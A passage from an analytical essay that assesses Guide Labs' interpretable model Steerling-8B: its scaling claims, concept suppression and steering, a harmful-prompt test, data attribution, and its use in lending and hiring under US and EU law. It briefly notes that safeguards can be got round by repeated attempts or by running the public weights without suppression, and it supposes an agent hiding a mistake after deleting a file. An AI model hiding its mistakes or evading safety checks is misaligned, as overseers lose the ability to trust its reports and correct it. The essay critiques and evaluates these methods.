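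This is good evidence that Atlas can name a group of words at least as well as a person can, but the second part covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. The words came from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study doesn't show whether the model's "sports" concept encodes only sports.

### Does it improve with size?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effect of model size from that of training data. Larger models had a lower concept loss and kept known and discovered concepts further apart, while models trained on more text had concepts that better matched their names. No single way of dividing a training run's compute between model size and data is therefore best for every measure.

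I am cautious about the claim that larger models detect concepts better, because the concept loss leaves little room to show improvement. Steerling-8B's concept loss is 0.002, averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. Atlas assigned about eight labels per passage in one test. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability would have a loss of about 0.0022. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues had measured detection by AUC and found it flat across model sizes.

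The result for separation is also mixed. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B did better than predicted, with an independence loss of 1.55 (lower is better) against a forecast of 2.16 based on compute alone. But the more detailed formula, which treats model size and data separately, predicted 0.62, and the model did much worse than that. The loss rose to 2.86 after instruction training.

Two problems in the main training run are another reason for caution about frontier models. Guide Labs gradually hid more of the text as training went on, which had looked fine in a small trial. At full scale, the MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. The known and discovered concepts also became entangled late in the run, which the small trials hadn't shown either. Training on another 150 billion tokens repaired most of the damage, but a developer spending hundreds of times more would want to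 find such problems earlier.

Guide Labs expects the module to take up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. This assumes that the library stays the same size, but the company hopes to expand it to millions of concepts. Each known concept currently needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would add about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as Steerling-8B has. Compressing the known concepts, as Guide Labs did with the discovered ones, would save space but force them to overlap.

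### New abilities and long tasks

Another worry is that a model built around labelled topics might not develop abilities that nobody planned for. Adebayo, Ismail and colleagues reply that the model still learns concepts of its own. It learned a concept for British spelling without a label, but that is much simpler than a new skill such as solving an unfamiliar kind of problem. A stronger reply is that nothing restricts what the layers below the module compute, and the residual carries whatever the concepts miss. But the new ability may then depend on the residual, which is the part of the prediction that has no explanation.

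Long reasoning and agent behaviour are harder to interpret with this approach. All but about 126 of the labels describe the content of a passage, and those 126 cover tone, demographic references and eight categories related to alignment. The "algebra" label could be equally active in a correct proof and a faulty one. If an agent deletes a file, we can't tell from "file management" whether it was following instructions or hiding a mistake. Guide Labs acknowledges that its library mostly describes topics and suggests that later versions could break an agent's decisions into concepts. Researchers can't test this idea on Steerling-8B, because its training stopped at imitating example answers and it has no record of completing long tasks.

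No outside group is known to have repeated the scaling experiments, and doing so would be expensive. The main training run for Steerling-8B took 320 GPUs about 21 days. Running the finished model is much easier. In Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer loaded the open weights and generated text without trouble, which confirms that the release works but not that its explanations are accurate. Guide Labs' code includes a notebook that splits each token's logit into known, discovered and residual parts. Anyone with a suitable GPU could use it to measure how much of the 84% comes from known concepts.

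## Tests of auditing and steering, and the case for trust

In March 2026 Guide Labs tried to use Steerling-8B's concepts to correct the model as well as describe it. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) sets out a two-stage procedure. In the audit, a developer takes a bad output, looks up the concepts that contributed most to it and retrieves training texts that resemble it. In the fix, the developer suppresses those concepts while the model runs, leaving its parameters unchanged. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, collecting examples of better behaviour and training the model further on them.

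The audit ranks concepts over a whole passage by adding up what each one contributed to the logits of the tokens the model wrote. If a concept added 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 to the logits of three tokens, its score for those tokens is 2.4.

Guide Labs could then suppress selected concepts, or it could take the concept strengths that go with the sentence "I cannot help with that" and impose them on the model when it received a harmful prompt. The second method doesn't need the audit, because the refusal pattern is the same whatever caused the harmful answer.

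*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains how suppression works in the current version. The software first pushes the hidden states away from the concept's direction at several layers. It then lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept favours:

new logit = old logit − s × max(0, a)

Here a measures how strongly the concept favours a token, and s is the strength of the suppression. With s = 2, the logit of a token with a = 1.5 falls by 3, and the logit of a token with a = −1 doesn't change. Without the max, the second token's logit would rise by 2. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing without the max, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

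### From 80% to 29%

For the main test, Guide Labs sampled prompts from WildGuard, a publicly available safety dataset, on subjects including weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Steerling-8B gave harmful responses to 80% of them without intervention and to 29% with suppression and response copying. Guide Labs says this reduction was larger than the one from fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples.

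The announcement omits the number of prompts and who judged the responses, and its text gives no rate for the fine-tuned model. The margin of error on the 29% would be about 9 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 3 with 1,000, so a fall of 51 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the sample was small.

A bigger gap is that Guide Labs reports no measure of text quality for this test. Garbled answers are usually harmless, so an intervention that damages the model's writing can look like a safety improvement. A good control would suppress the same number of randomly chosen concepts equally strongly. If harmful answers fell almost as much, the audit would have contributed little to the drop.

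The comparison with fine-tuning is also weak, because Guide Labs fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model instead of Steerling-8B. Suppose the Llama model went from 60% harmful answers to 30%. Its final rate would be about the same as Steerling-8B's, but that wouldn't show which method works better on the same model. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B on the 10,000 examples would, and it would also show whether the two methods work better together.

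Another problem with copying the refusal pattern is that someone has to decide which prompts should trigger it. If the harmful prompts were already identified, a simple program could reach 0% by printing "I cannot help with that" in response to each one. The method is useful only if the model still answers ordinary requests, such as a question about storing household chemicals safely, and Guide Labs doesn't report how often the model refused those.

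For a safety claim, 29% is still a high failure rate. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, a user who tried five times would succeed at least once 82% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some prompts may fail every time. But someone who wants a harmful answer will look for prompts that work, whereas this test used a sample from a dataset.

The result supports the claim that the interventions made harmful answers much less common in a base model that developers hadn't trained to refuse. It doesn't establish that the model is safe to offer to the public. Guide Labs called the test an initial evaluation and said it had only begun to check the method's reliability. Steerling-8B's weights are also public, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the suppression.

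### Similar texts are not causes

The other half of the audit is a search for training texts. In the March edition of Adebayo's essay, Guide Labs says it can trace which training documents "drove" an output. In its technical paper, the company makes a much weaker claim, that the tool finds similar texts, not causes.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines this kind of attribution as similarity in the model's own representation, and adds that the scores are meaningful only if they don't come from an outside measure. But a different model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, produced the 11 billion lists of 1,024 numbers in the search index. Steerling-8B represents a passage with 4,096 numbers, so Guide Labs trained a small network to translate between the two representations.

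The translator is trained to produce the same list that the Qwen model would produce for a passage. A perfect translator would therefore match the Qwen model's list, and the search results would contain no information about Steerling-8B beyond the words it wrote. The search would return a list of similar training texts even for a paragraph written by a person.

Guide Labs tested the index by using 1,000 of its own passages as queries. The search returned the original passage among the top ten results 96.8% of the time, which is good for a system that compresses each passage's list from 4,096 bytes to 64. The test shows that the search can find a passage already in the index, but not that the translator works or that the retrieved passages had any effect on the output.

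Retrieval can still help an auditor. If a model gives an outdated medical recommendation and the search finds an old guideline with the same advice, the developer has a reason to check the data. But deleting that guideline might change nothing, because thousands of other texts could have taught the model the same thing. Before saying that the suspected texts caused the recommendation, the developer would have to retrain a model without them, or at least estimate the effect of removing them.

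### Steering against a simple prompt

Steering can amplify a concept as well as suppress it. Amplification adds the concept's direction to the hidden states so that the model writes more about it. In February 2026, Guide Labs tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A Mistral model scored how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it was written. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371, a loss of 16%.

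The later paper compared steering with the obvious alternative of asking for the concept in the prompt, which the earlier test had left out. Guide Labs chose 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed opening. In one condition it put the concept's name and description in the prompt, and in another it steered the model. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and their harmonic mean is low if either score is low.

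| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but produced much worse text. Roughly a third of concepts never became active during generation, however strongly Guide Labs pushed the model towards them. The company concluded that the model could not respond to such a push because its training had never included one. Steering was evidently unreliable even though the model's parameters included each concept's exact direction.

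Guide Labs therefore trained the model to respond to steering. It marked which tokens expressed which concepts in about 400 million tokens of text. During four short training phases, it added a concept's direction at the tokens that expressed it, and rewarded the model for activating the concept and favouring words typical of it. In a smaller trial that isolated this step, the harmonic mean rose from 1.09 to 1.19, with little change on capability tests. Some of the gain may come from the model using typical words more often, since the training rewarded that.

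Even after the further training, steering only matched the earlier score for prompting. The comparison does not include a prompting score for the improved model, but that score would probably be higher too. Guide Labs' claim that steering avoids the unreliability of prompts therefore needs a harder test, such as a conversation in which the user tries to talk the model out of its instructions.

Developers can also steer ordinary models quite effectively without training concepts into them. Researchers find a direction by comparing the model's hidden states for texts with and without a concept, then add that direction to the hidden states while the model runs. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, one recent method succeeded for about 95% of 512 concepts, compared with less than half for earlier methods. This percentage can't be compared with Guide Labs' scores because the concepts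 and the definition of success were different.

Side effects are a problem for both approaches. Steering can look safe on familiar prompts but still weaken a model's defences against unfamiliar ones. In October 2026, researchers released *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a suite of tests for such damage. Guide Labs' two scores, for concept and quality, wouldn't show that a steered model had become worse at arithmetic or easier to manipulate.

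*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, comes closest to a direct comparison. It steered both Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded that such steering could not correct the models' errors, even though the internal representations contained nearly all the necessary information. This is evidence against the idea that finding the right concept leads directly to a fix.

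However, the study has limits as a comparison of the two designs. Qwen had been trained to follow instructions, while the Steerling-8B released that February had not. The researchers steered Steerling-8B by replacing concept strengths at the concept module, but Guide Labs had trained it to respond to directions added at earlier layers. They also described all 33,732 known concepts as medical, when only about 8% of the library falls under medicine.

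A cleaner experiment would use Steerling-8B alone. Researchers could estimate a direction for "sports" from its hidden states, as they would with any other model, and compare it with the direction Guide Labs built in. Using the same prompts and judge for both would show what the built-in direction adds, but no such comparison is known.

### Neutral wording and fair decisions

Guide Labs' chat service, Clarity, lets people try steering. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) first ask it about the fauna of Africa. A panel beside the answer lists the concepts involved, including wildlife, as they say one would expect. They then amplify "Marine Sea Life" and get an answer about fish.

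A plausible list in such a panel is weak evidence that the explanation is right, though it would understandably make people trust the system. A separate program that labelled the topic of the finished answer would also produce "wildlife". For the same reason, Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2018 against judging highlighted images by eye.

In the next demonstration, Plant and Guo ask the model to describe a computer scientist, and the description is strongly male. When they suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral. From this they conclude that "we can be more confident in this chatbot's ability to support the hiring process."

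The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppression lowers the logits of words that a concept favours, so its most direct effect should be on wording, but hiring depends on which candidates the model recommends. Suppose the model scores two CVs that are identical except for the name, giving 7.2 to the man and 6.8 to the woman. After suppression it might write "the candidate" in both assessments and still give scores of 7.2 and 6.8. The bias would remain, and a recruiter reading the assessments would find it harder to notice.

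The choice of concept is also odd, because the name "Person-Role Nouns" doesn't refer to gender, yet suppressing the concept removed the male wording. The concept may carry information about gender that its label omits, which would be concept leakage. Or avoiding nouns for people's roles may have left the model with fewer places to use a gendered word. A single example isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

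A proper test would give the model many pairs of CVs that differ only in details suggesting gender, and compare its recommendations with and without suppression. It would also check whether the model still ranked qualified candidates above unqualified ones, because giving everyone the same score would remove the gender gap but make the model useless to an employer.

Adebayo gives the example of a lender whose model should consider an applicant's financial records but not race. Turning off the model's concept for race may not be enough, because other facts, such as a postcode, can act as proxies for race.

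Suppose two racial groups of applicants have identical finances. In group A, 80% live in the north of a city and 20% in the south, and in group B the proportions are reversed. If the model approves 70% of applicants from the north and 40% from the south, it will approve 64% of group A and 46% of group B without using race.

Suppressing the race concept might have no effect here. Steerling-8B learned its 38 concepts for demographic references from labels on text passages, so an application that contains a postcode but never mentions race might not activate any of them. The postcode could still affect the decision through concepts about housing or neighbourhoods, through discovered concepts, or through the residual. A report showing a zero contribution from race would be accurate but would falsely reassure the lender.

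Concepts could still help the lender investigate. If "neighbourhoods" contributed heavily to refusals, the lender would have a reason to remove the postcode and rerun the applications. But to find out whether the decisions were fair, it would have to compare outcomes for similar applicants of different races. It would need to know or estimate their race for that test, even though the model must not use it.

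### What the law asks a lender to explain

Guide Labs' commercial argument is that companies in regulated industries need models they can explain. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people who are refused credit a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, such as too little income for the amount requested.

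An applicant who is refused needs to know which fact counted against the application, and a concept score alone does not identify that fact. "Personal debt" might contribute 1.8 to the logit for "refuse", but the concept could be equally active for an applicant with large debts and one who has just paid them off. Someone would have to work out which fact the score reflects and check that they were right.

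Input attribution, which scores the words of the application, comes closer. It might show that the phrase "missed two payments" mattered most. When Clarity opened, Plant and Guo listed this feature as still to come, so the service lacked the explanation a lender would probably need most.

The method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which adds up gradients along a path from a masked word to the real one, also has a weakness. The model was trained on the two ends of this path but not on the blends of mask and word in between, although Guide Labs says that it was trained on the states along the path. For a credit decision, it would be simpler to mask the phrase, run the model again and see whether the answer changed.

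The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. Systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants are generally high-risk. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to show how the model computed each word.

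The right to an explanation was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. That year, EU legislators agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as lending and hiring to 2 December 2027. The right is in a different chapter of the act, so the delay doesn't obviously cover it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, so it is debatable how much force it has before December 2027.

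Neither law requires a model with built-in interpretability. A lender can meet the American rule with any method that gives accurate and specific reasons, and it may not need a language model for loan applications whose data fit in a table. A short list of rules like Wang and Rudin's would provide the reasons directly. Steerling-8B would be more useful when the decision depends on long documents, such as letters or business plans, if its explanations proved accurate on those documents.

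Plant and Guo invited companies to develop versions for their own fields but named no customers, and the March announcement on alignment names none either. With no deployment to examine, the case for trust in lending and hiring depends on demonstrations in which the model made no lending or hiring decisions.
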